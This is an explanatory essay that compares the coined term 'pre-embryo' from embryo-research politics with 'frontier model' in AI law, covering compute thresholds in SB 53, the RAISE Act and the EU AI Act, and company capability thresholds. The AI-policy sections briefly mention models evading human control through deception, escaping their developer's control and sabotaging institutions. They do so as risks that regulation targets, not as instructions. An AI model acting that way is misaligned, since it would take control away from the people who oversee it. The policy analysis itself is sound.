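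A stipulated definition only fixes what a word will mean. A lease may state that "winter" runs from October to March, and nobody can refute it by pointing out that October was warm. The Voluntary Licensing Authority's guidelines of 1985 read like a definition of this kind. In the passage that Ferrer Colomer and Pastor quote, the authority described the dividing cells and added, "we propose to give the name 'pre-embryo'". A stipulation can be useful or confusing, but it can't be false, and it doesn't tell anyone how to treat the thing named. If the authority had called the first fortnight "stage one", MPs would have been no closer to a decision. (Grobstein was not quite the first to print "pre-embryo", as it turns out. McNaughton used it in 1960 without explaining it.)

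### Persuasive definitions

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described a more powerful kind of definition in "Persuasive Definitions", published in the journal Mind in 1938, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. A speaker takes a familiar word that both describes something and arouses strong feeling. The speaker then changes what the word describes, usually by making a vague meaning more exact, but not the feeling it arouses. The aim is "a redirection of people's attitudes", though Stevenson allowed that the speaker might pursue it unconsciously.

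His example, retold in ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, is a conversation about a friend with little education. One speaker says the friend lacks culture. The other, who admires the friend's imagination and originality, replies that the friend has a deeper culture than many educated people. Both still value culture, but the second speaker has changed who counts as having it.

"Pre-embryo" does not fit this pattern well, because it was unfamiliar and people had no settled feelings about it. McLaren instead redefined "embryo", narrowing it to the part that becomes the fetus, so any respect people felt for embryos no longer applied to the first two weeks. Stevenson also described the converse, a "persuasive quasi-definition", which changes the feeling that goes with a term but not its descriptive meaning. Calling an early embryo a "pre-embryo" comes close to that, since the new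 name refers to the same cells but evokes less feeling.

"Unborn child" is a better example of a persuasive definition than either. "Child" is a familiar and highly emotive word. People commonly speak of an unborn child late in pregnancy, and Powell's supporters extended the phrase to a few cells in a dish, expecting it to evoke the same protective feeling.

ICAR objects that Stevenson was unfair to the first speaker in his story, who also relies on a definition of culture but gets to present it as the plain truth. In the embryo debate, too, the broad sense of "embryo" was a definition, though a better established one. ICAR proposes a more useful criterion, that a definition is suspect if its maker draws it up with a particular case in mind and then applies it to that case. "Pre-embryo" does badly by this standard, because the Warnock Committee recommended a limit at the streak in July 1984,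 and less than a year later the licensing authority defined a stage that ended at the same point.

### Who draws the line

Anyone can define a word, but people take more notice of some definitions than others. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) examines how scientists secure that advantage. Gieryn uses "boundary-work" to mean describing science to the public in ways that set it apart from other activities, usually as superior to them. This can help scientists gain authority and careers, deny both to rivals, and protect their research from political interference.

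One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, who ran the Royal Institution in London in the later nineteenth century. The Church of England held national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera, and clergymen credited prayer when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid. Tyndall backed a proposal that the nation pray for the patients of one hospital, so that someone could compare the death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but proposing it was a way of claiming disease as a subject for scientists.

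Scholars have since used the idea to study how expert advisers and regulators separate scientific tasks from political ones, according to a passage on the website STS Infrastructures. McLaren and her colleagues made such a separation by treating the naming of early stages as a matter for embryologists and leaving Parliament to decide what researchers could do. This is sensible as long as the name doesn't suggest an answer to Parliament's question. If it does, the scientists have decided part of that question while appearing to decide only a scientific one.

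Critics of the term "pre-embryo" did boundary-work too. Kischer complained in the 1990s that developmental biologists were taking over the language of human embryology, and some opponents dismissed Grobstein, who worked on mammals, as an expert on amphibians. Boundary-work explains why people draw a line where it suits them, but it doesn't show that the line is wrong. For example, Tyndall wanted prestige for science, but he was still right that a claim to cure disease can be tested.

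Governments also draw such lines. Sheila Jasanoff (2005), in *In the democracies of DNA*, compares how Britain, Germany and the United States handle what she calls "ontological ordering", deciding what kind of thing a new entity is so that institutions know how to treat it. On her account, British law in effect regards an embryo of less than fourteen days as not biologically continuous with fully developed human life, so researchers may use it. German law gives the embryo full human dignity from when the nuclei of egg and sperm fuse. When she wrote, German doctors could create only the embryos they were going to implant, three at most, so there would normally be no spare ones. In the United States, President George W. Bush promised in 2005 to veto federal money for "science which destroys life in order to save life", which gives an embryo a few days old the same standing as a patient.

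The embryos were the same in all three countries, so biology can't have determined these answers. Franklin likewise concludes from the Warnock papers that lawmakers could have used different biological evidence to justify different laws.

Jasanoff's description of the British line is slightly overstated, because a law can allow an embryo to be destroyed without denying what it might have become. Clarke told MPs that development was continuous, and the Act requires a licence for research on even a day-old embryo, which would be odd if the law treated that embryo as unconnected to a human life.

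A later article, *Borderlands of Life* (Jasanoff and Metzler, 2018), separates uncertainty about what a laboratory embryo is from uncertainty about how people ought to treat it and about who should supervise them. In these terms, a definition settles a question of value when it appears only to describe what a thing is but also determines how people ought to treat it.

### The charge against "pre-embryo"

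In *What is an Embryo?*, the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops accuses supporters of destructive embryo research of coining "pre-embryo" to justify it. According to the Catholic magazine *America*, the theologian Gilbert Meilaender urged members of a federal bioethics commission to be honest. He told them that if they wanted to endorse public funding for stem cell research, they should not do it by pretending that an unimplanted embryo is not an embryo.

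1. The term has a contested moral judgement built into it.
2. People who use the term take it for a description.
3. Anyone who rejects the judgement must therefore begin by fighting over the word.
4. So one side wins the dispute without having to argue for its judgement.

If a judgement is part of a word's meaning, nobody can use the word and reject the judgement. A person can't call someone a blackguard and add that this is no criticism. But Ford wrote of "pre-embryos" and still thought it wrong to destroy them, so low status is not part of the term's meaning, though the term may suggest it. The prefix does suggest that the real embryo comes later, and a suggestion can influence people who would reject the same claim if someone stated it.

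Some users took "pre-embryo" for a description, or presented it as one. In *Who or What is the Preembryo?* (1991), McCormick quotes Grobstein as saying that the reason for the term was "its greater accuracy" and that its implications for status "were not at issue". Grobstein may have been sincere about the committee's discussion, but in 1979 he had called the same embryos "prepersons", which is not an anatomical term. Patients who read the word on a consent form were probably the least likely to notice any judgement in it.

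Opponents spent much effort disputing the word, but they did not always have to. Powell declined to define the embryo at all and came close to winning. The dispute becomes hard to avoid once a powerful institution adopts the term. In Davis v. Davis, the Tennessee Supreme Court questioned whether Lejeune, who had testified against the word, was qualified to give an opinion. Lejeune was not neutral about language himself, since he called the frozen embryos "tiny human beings".

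The conclusion is false for Britain, where Parliament argued about the embryo for six years. It also doesn't follow from the earlier steps, because people can fight over a word and win, and the fight may make everyone else notice the judgement. The earlier steps do support a weaker conclusion, that someone who says "embryo" in a room where everyone else says "pre-embryo" has to defend an ordinary word before getting to the point. That is unfair, but much less unfair than if the other side won without an argument.

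### The case for coining terms

A law can't treat cases differently without first sorting them. Piciocchi and Martinelli point out that the same behaviour may be murder, manslaughter or no crime, depending on how lawyers classify the circumstances. They also give the example of death, which doctors once established by the heart and lungs. The way people die hadn't changed, but the law moved to a test based on the brain because organ transplants required one.

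The example of death is less reassuring than it looks, because lawmakers changed what a familiar word describes while keeping its great moral force, just as in Stevenson's account. They could instead have kept the old definition and stated that surgeons may take organs from patients whose brains have permanently stopped working. The new definition may also be a better account of what death is, as its defenders hold, but that needs a separate argument, because the usefulness of transplants doesn't show what death is.

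Existing terms are not neutral either. *The Camouflaged Metaphysics of Embryos*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares calling an embryo "just a clump of cells" to calling a symphony a bunch of notes on a page. It also rejects "baby" for a fertilised egg, because raw materials are not the same as the product. The legal meaning of "embryo" has also changed. European law forbids patents on industrial or commercial uses of human embryos, and in 2011 the European Court of Justice held that the word covered unfertilised eggs that scientists had stimulated to divide. In 2014 the court excluded such eggs if they had no inherent capacity to develop into a human being.

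A new term can clarify a debate if the people who coin it are open about what they want. Piciocchi and Martinelli describe how some scientists distinguish "cisgenic" plants, whose added genes come from the pool that conventional breeders already use, from "transgenic" plants, which contain foreign genes. The distinction is meant partly to win lighter European regulation for cisgenic plants. The name refers to where the gene came from, so a critic can ask directly whether that affects safety.

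McLaren made the same claim for her own term, insisting that the issue was not "about cosmetics but about clarity". She was right that biologists used "embryo" in two senses, and that this confused people. But they already called the smaller part the "embryo proper", and could have kept "embryo" for the whole.

### Four questions to ask of a term

These arguments suggest four questions for judging a term, whether it is new or old.

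1. Does the conclusion survive if a plain description replaces the term?
2. Is the moral premise stated?
3. Who chose the boundary, and what do they gain?
4. Who can change it?

Stating a premise helps only if people act on it. The Warnock report gave the embryo a "special status", which sounds like a moral premise in its favour, but David Albert Jones, in *The “special status” of the human embryo in the United Kingdom*, doubts that it had much effect. He reports that by 2008 British clinics and laboratories had destroyed or discarded 1.2 million embryos, while the regulator had refused only one research licence, which the applicants then won on appeal. The low number of refusals is weak evidence by itself, because the regulator helped researchers develop their projects. But Jones also quotes Warnock, who wrote of the embryo in 1987 that "no harm could come to it by its being destroyed".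 If that was the working premise, the report's restrictions protected the feelings of people who object to the research, and the embryo had no status of its own. Although "special status" is made of ordinary words, it hid the premise at least as well as "pre-embryo" did.

Knowing who gains from a definition helps us decide how carefully to check the boundary it draws, but the people who gain may still be right. Both "pre-embryo" and "unborn child" need checking because each had supporters who stood to gain from it. A funder of embryo research and a medical college had founded the authority that adopted "pre-embryo", and researchers had an interest in keeping their work legal. Campaigners who said "unborn child" stood to gain support for opposing abortion as well as embryo research.

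The licensing authority could have redefined "pre-embryo" at any of its meetings, without asking ministers. Only Parliament can change the fourteen-day limit, which makes the limit slow to correct but gives people who oppose a change the chance to defend it publicly. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has called for "agile and anticipatory" regulation of fertility treatment and embryo research. Such rules would be easier to correct, but if a regulator could move a boundary without a vote in Parliament, opponents would lose that chance.

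### Replacing the words

Asking whether a conclusion survives a plain description takes more work, and a short argument shows how to do it.

- Only an embryo has a claim to protection from destructive research.
- A pre-embryo is not yet an embryo.
- Therefore a pre-embryo has no claim to protection from destructive research.

The reasoning is valid, and someone who had just learned the word might accept both premises. But replacing "pre-embryo" with "human embryo less than fourteen days old" turns the middle line into "A human embryo less than fourteen days old is not yet an embryo", which contradicts itself, so the argument fails.

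McLaren could reply that the middle line is true if "embryo" means the embryo proper. But the opening line must then use the word the same way, so it means that nothing deserves protection until the embryo proper has formed. Few people would accept that without a reason. The original argument seemed sound because readers could take "embryo" broadly in one line and narrowly in the next.

Supporters of research can repair the argument by giving the reason in place of the word.

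- Only something that can no longer become two individuals has a claim to protection from destructive research.
- A human embryo less than fourteen days old can still become two individuals.
- Therefore a human embryo less than fourteen days old has no claim to protection from destructive research.

This version doesn't need the word "pre-embryo". Its moral premise is explicit, so Lee and George can challenge it with their flatworm example, and an embryologist can check its biological premise. The repaired argument may still be unsound, but an opponent can now say exactly where it fails.

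The same treatment works on the other side's term.

- It is wrong to kill a child for other people's benefit.
- Embryo research kills unborn children for other people's benefit.
- Therefore embryo research is wrong.

After the replacement, the middle line reads "Embryo research kills human embryos less than fourteen days old for other people's benefit". Supporters of research would admit that this is true, but the conclusion no longer follows, because the opening line is about children. Restoring the argument requires the added premise that a human embryo less than fourteen days old has the same claim to life as a child, which is what the two sides disagree about.

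Someone could object that the replacement is loaded too, because it contains "human embryo", the phrase McLaren wanted to reserve for a later stage. A more cautious description would be "what grows from a fertilised human egg in its first fourteen days". This wording removes the contradiction in the middle line of the first argument, but the opening line still needs the same defence, and the argument about children still needs its missing premise.

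People who used "unborn child" stated the premise behind their term more readily than people who used "pre-embryo". The petitioners of 1985 declared that the newly fertilised embryo was a human being, so anyone who disagreed could dispute that premise directly. Grobstein and the American committee denied that "pre-embryo" implied anything about moral status, so their critics had to identify the premise before they could argue against it.

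## "Frontier model" as a coined category

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, who popularised the term "frontier AI", put the reason for regulating it into the definition. Their paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Developers train foundation models on very broad data, and people then adapt them to many tasks; the language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities are helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation aimed at individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

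"Frontier AI Regulation" referred to "what we term 'frontier AI'", but the phrase was slightly older. A footnote quoted a different definition from a paper on testing models for extreme risks, which Toby Shevlane and others had published two months earlier. That definition covered models that came close to or exceeded the average abilities of the best existing ones and that differed from other models in scale, design or skills. "Frontier" was already an ordinary word for the leading edge of a technology, so readers did not have to learn it the way they had to learn "pre-embryo".

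### From a policy paper to a summit

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, had twenty-four authors. Four listed OpenAI among their affiliations, two listed Google DeepMind, one Microsoft, and one the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Another worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. The other fifteen came from universities, research institutes, think tanks and a law firm. According to a notice on the first page, the authors did not all endorse every claim and did not speak for their employers. Companies that build large models therefore had a substantial part in defining the category, though their staff were a minority of the authors.

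Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards. The Forum defined frontier models as large models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition no longer mentioned danger. Read strictly, it also excludes almost every model soon after release, because a model cannot exceed the best existing models once it is one of them.

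The British government adopted the word that autumn. It renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and on 1 and 2 November it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the summit's declaration, twenty-eight countries and the European Union said that particular risks arose at the "frontier" of AI. They took this to mean highly capable general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones at the time, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm.

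These definitions can cover different models, because a model's danger depends on what people could do with it, while its place at the frontier depends on what other models can do. If all the leading models were harmless, some would still be frontier models under the Forum's definition, but none would be under the July paper's. Anderljung and colleagues thought this was roughly the situation in 2023. They wrote that no broadly capable model yet appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and advised regulators to assume that the next generation could. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, notes that people often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably, which makes such differences easy to miss.

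### Laws that count operations

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for a law. Someone would have to judge whether a model was likely to be dangerous before anyone knew whether the rules on testing for danger applied to it. Some of the authors would have preferred a definition that needs no such judgement, in which frontier development is work aimed at new and broad abilities.

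"Frontier AI Regulation" suggested a compute threshold as one practical option. A model would fall under a rule if its training used more than a set amount of computation, with 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) given as an example. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. The number also roughly tracks the model's abilities and the developer's wealth, since 2023 estimates put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at close to $100 million or more.

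President Biden used the same figure in an executive order of 30 October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order used the term "dual-use foundation model". It set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because even a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

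California made "frontier model" a legal term in September 2025, when it enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train. The total includes operations used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the developer rewards a model for good results. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

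New York took longer to settle on a definition. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained that it would burden large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that adopt California's definition. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes how a $500 million revenue test replaced the computing cost test. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

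The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold and a different name. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can try to show that its model above the threshold does not present such risks, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

The Commission can therefore treat the number of operations as evidence about a model, while California treats it as the whole test. In California, a model that used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model and one that used 9 × 10²⁵ is not, regardless of how capable either is. California gave up some accuracy for certainty, as Parliament did in 1990 when it allowed late-developing embryos no extra time.

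### A worked calculation

Developers commonly estimate training computation as six operations per parameter per token. A parameter is an adjustable number inside a model, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

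Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

The European Union would presume that this model has systemic risk, because the total is nine times its threshold. California would not class it as a frontier model, because the total is 10% below the state's threshold. Each further trillion tokens adds 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the developer would exceed California's threshold after about 3.3 trillion more. Reinforcement learning could also push the total above the threshold, although the estimate of six operations is less suited to it, because the model has to generate attempts as well as learn from them.

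The total computation used in training is a poor measure of how good a model is. A model with twice as many parameters, trained on half as many tokens, has the same total. A developer with cleaner data and a better method might build an equally capable model with half the computation. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count toward the total. In SB 53, the paragraph on what to count does not mention the computation a larger model uses to write training text for a smaller one, although this can be an effective way to improve the smaller model.

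### At the frontier and under the limit

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's training trends in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which made the gap between computation and ability much clearer. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid improvement in training methods.

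A LessWrong user quotes Kaplan's further remark that in many cases the models used "considerably less", and adds that the count includes reinforcement learning (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). The models are therefore below the limit even by California's method of counting. Another user replies that the statement covers most of the models but not all, so the largest may well have exceeded 10²⁶.

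A company can therefore release one of the world's most capable models without releasing a "frontier model". Under SB 53 it would not have to publish a transparency report for that model. If the model caused a serious safety incident, the company would not have to report it, since the law only encourages developers to report incidents with foundation models that are not frontier models. This has apparently happened. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the limit of 10²⁶, used by itself, had left an incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face outside the rules.

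Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. That counts against the suspicion that Anthropic wants a limit convenient to itself, though the remark also promotes the company.

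A lower limit would close much of the gap at present. But outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, a model from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a limit of 10²⁵ would also cover models that fell behind the frontier long ago. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this problem, pointing out that the same amount of computation yields more ability each year. They suggested that a threshold could fall by a formula, much as governments adjust sums set in law for inflation. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a limit of 10²⁶ set in 2023 would have fallen to 1.25 × 10²⁵ by 2026.

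A limit that falls over time tracks danger better than it tracks the frontier. Suppose a leading model can give useful help to somebody making a biological weapon. Two years later, a much cheaper model that is nowhere near the frontier may be able to give the same help. Unless society's defences have improved, the cheaper model is as dangerous as the leading one was, and more people can afford to build it. A law aimed at danger therefore has to cover smaller and smaller developers as they gain this ability, even though a law aimed at the frontier would leave them out. When the term "frontier model" was new, both kinds of law would have covered nearly the same few companies, so one term could serve both aims.

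California's legislators anticipated this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. A fourteen-day limit on embryo research does not have this problem, because embryos develop at the same rate now as they did in 1984.

backslashN observed that most proposals for international agreements on AI, like these laws, depend on monitoring large amounts of computation, and worried that dangerous models might soon need too little for anyone to notice. The reply was that whether this happens depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require, which outsiders can only estimate because laboratories usually keep their figures secret.

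### Which harms count and who has to comply

All these definitions depend on a choice about which harms justify special rules. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escapes its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot gave fatal medical advice to 200 people on separate occasions, the deaths would not count, because they did not come from one incident and medical advice is not on the list.

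Disinformation is not on California's list either, although it was one of the four examples in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The European Union's code of practice does include harmful manipulation, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Choosing which harms to include is a political decision. According to an official analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to SB 53 folded "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk and added exemptions for lawful activity of the federal government, for information already available in much the same form elsewhere, and for losses in the value of shares. There are sensible reasons for these exemptions, but they mean that the definition excludes deaths caused by the federal government's lawful use of a model.

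The rules also exempt some developers from certain duties because of their revenue. In California, a company with revenue of $400 million that trained a model on 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a basic transparency report. Unlike a company with revenue of $600 million, it would not have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk or summarise its risk assessments. The same model would be just as dangerous at either company. The exemption reflects a judgement that, at least for now, the burden on smaller companies outweighs the extra safety.

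The judgement has a respectable defence. Compliance takes lawyers, testers and time, which a university laboratory or a start-up may not have. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a clear exemption for all models under about 10²⁶ operations, so that small and academic developers, who they expected to add very little risk, would always know they were exempt. The Center for Data Innovation argues that laws on frontier AI should stay focused on exceptional risks, since other laws deal with discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data. Those laws, in states including Colorado and Illinois, apply to how people use a system, whatever its size. They deal with discrimination better than a compute threshold would, because small programs can also reject job applicants unfairly.

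### Objections to the name

Gina Helfrich, who works on the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, argued in "The harms of terminology" (2024) that people should reject the term "frontier AI". In her account, people who regard AI as a threat to human existence promoted the term, and the British taskforce and the Bletchley summit spread it. She argues that the term adds to the hype about AI and shifts attention from the harms existing systems cause to imagined future dangers. She also objects that "frontier" evokes the colonial idea of empty land awaiting settlers, when people already lived there.

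Changing the word would meet the colonial objection, since the laws would work just as well if they said "large model". Her complaint about attention is more serious, because a new name would not resolve it. Ministers have limited time, and a summit on catastrophic risk uses time they could spend on biased hiring software. Other laws answer this only partly, since a legislature can pass a law and then neglect it. But the dangers in the 2023 definition were predictions, which may prove correct. Someone who thinks it likely that models will help people make weapons has a good reason to give the matter its own laws, whatever name is used.

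Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face raises a different objection in *Bigger, Better, and Shinier* (2026), a set of conference slides. Jernite asks whom the "frontier" framing benefits, and notes that a single frontier implies that bigger is better and that power belongs at the centre. Jernite lists other frontiers on which smaller developers lead or compete, including openness, speed, small size and cheap training, and gives the example of an Alibaba model that cost under $1.5 million. Hugging Face distributes other companies' openly available models, so it would gain from more attention to them. Still, Anthropic's figures support part of the objection, because they show that progress in efficiency can also be progress in ability.

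A company that calls its product a frontier model both warns people about it and praises it, which is an unusual combination. Some people choose such terms carefully for their effect. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises people who want to influence governments to pick terms that are accurate and have no "unnecessarily negative connotations" for the audience. This is ordinary good advice about communication, and McLaren could have given it in 1985. But when terms are chosen this way, an audience's comfort with a term is no evidence that it puts the category's boundary in the right place.

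### Putting the term to the test

Nobody who shaped the term "frontier model" appears to have drawn on the embryo debate, so the comparison with "pre-embryo" is between two terms with separate histories. The four questions for judging a term still apply to both.

The plain description that replaces "frontier model" depends on the speaker's definition. Take the claim that frontier models need special regulation because they could severely endanger the public. Under the 2023 definition, the reason is true by definition, since a model that could not do so would not be a frontier model, but this doesn't show whether any such model exists. Under California's definition, the reason becomes "general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train could severely endanger the public", which may well be true but needs evidence. People can mistakenly accept the claim under the first definition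 and then apply it under the second, much as they can confuse the broad and narrow senses of "embryo". They can also make the reverse mistake of concluding that a model below the training threshold must be safe.

The moral premise is much easier to find than it was with "pre-embryo", because it is written into a clause of SB 53. Anyone who thinks a threshold of 50 deaths is too high, or that separate deaths should count as much as simultaneous ones, can point to that clause and propose a different one. The premise is harder to see in the name, because "frontier" sounds like a technical description and readers can't tell from it that legislators have ranked some harms above others.

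Companies that build the largest models helped choose the boundary of "frontier model", just as scientists who wanted to study embryos helped choose the boundary of "pre-embryo". But the scientists' category supported the case for allowing research that others wanted to ban, while the companies' category brought them new duties. The companies may still benefit, because a rule that covers only a few abilities does not affect most of their ordinary business, and expensive requirements can keep rivals out. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that regulation which relies on the industry's expertise may come to favour the industry.

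The definition is easier to change in some places than in others. The European Commission can change its threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In California only the Legislature can change the definition, but the Department of Technology must advise legislators every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether "frontier model" still applies to models at the frontier. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on dates would meet all three conditions better than a count of training operations, which outsiders can seldom check. Developers can also take a model out of the category by training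 it more efficiently, even if they aren't trying to avoid the law.

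## Capability thresholds as limits on AI development

The companies that build the most capable models also set their own limits, called capability thresholds, based on what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it. To write one, a company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and chooses tests for it. It then decides what level of ability would be worrying and which safeguards it will need once a model reaches that level. Some safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help, while others stop thieves from copying the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model.

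Anthropic published its first policy based on capability thresholds in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The company can therefore normally continue developing a model that crosses a threshold, but under different conditions.

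### Biological weapons in three frameworks

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain, and use, such weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The upper threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

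Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without people. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework distinguishes users by their resources instead of their training. A model reaches the lower level if its help to people with low to medium resources adds to the expected harm on a severe scale, judged against a set of reference scenarios.

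These thresholds are similar but not interchangeable. A group of trained biologists with no money would fit Google DeepMind's description, but its members are not novices in OpenAI's sense. All three companies describe the amount of help with an adjective or leave it to a judgement about scenarios, and none states in the threshold itself how many more people would have to be able to make a weapon before the help counted as "significant", "meaningful" or "severe".

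### Abilities, baselines and who decides

A company first has to choose which abilities to list. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the danger from it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself meet all five conditions. Persuasion was on OpenAI's original list, but the company removed it in 2025. Anthropic's current table has no row for cyberattacks but has one for models that might sabotage the institutions that rely on them.

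Requiring that a danger be measurable is practical, because nobody can apply a threshold without being able to tell when a model has crossed it. But a danger can be serious even if nobody yet knows how to measure it. OpenAI puts less well understood dangers into separate research categories, so they are at least not ignored.

How much a model helps also depends on what people could have done without it, so a company needs a baseline. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. OpenAI's High threshold uses the tools available in 2021. A past baseline includes risk that companies create together, which a comparison with rivals' current models can miss. Suppose five companies each release an equally capable model, and together the models double the number of people who could make a weapon. If one company withdrew its model, users could go to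 the other four, so each company adds almost no risk compared with a world that contains its rivals' models, even though the five models together caused the whole increase.

Rivals can still affect what a company does after a threshold is crossed. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its systems add little to the risk that other developers' systems already impose. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must both approve. The company must also report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. The argument can be reasonable,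 because a company that withdraws alone may prevent no harm, but all five companies in the example could make it at the same time.

Each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's scaling policy, make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. Anthropic must get an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model beyond the company's threshold for automated research and omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Reviewers can publish their disagreement unless the review is private, but they cannot stop a release.

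### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required level three for any model past the lower threshold for weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models were past this threshold, but it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4. Although it had not concluded that the model was past the threshold, it activated level three as a precaution at the launch on 22 May (Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025)). This made the model's weights harder to steal and added measures to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

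In one of Anthropic's tests, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, the report Anthropic publishes with a release, those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, about two and a half times as much. The groups were small, and someone with a good plan may still be unable to acquire a weapon. Even with thousands of volunteers, someone would still have had to decide whether that increase counted as significant help.

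Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* put the burden of proof on the company when it was unclear whether a model had reached a threshold. From October 2024 Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from every threshold. Under the version in force in May 2025, it could release a model if it had made that case or had the level-three safeguards in place. In 1990 Parliament had likewise prevented researchers from benefiting from doubt about the primitive streak, by treating the streak as having appeared by the end of the fourteenth day.

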